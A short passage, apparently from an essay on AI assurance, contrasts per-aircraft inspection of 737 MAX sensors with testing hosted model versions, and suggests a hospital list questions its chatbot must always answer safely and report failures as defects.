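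Physical inspection has no close equivalent for hosted models either. Airlines tested the sensors on every 737 MAX because each aircraft has its own parts and repair history. Copies of the same model version do not wear out, so many clients can learn something useful from one good test. But each client adds its own instructions and filters, and cannot inspect the model's internals. The hospital can still set its own standard by listing the questions its chatbot must always answer safely, and report any failure as a defect, whichever version produced it.
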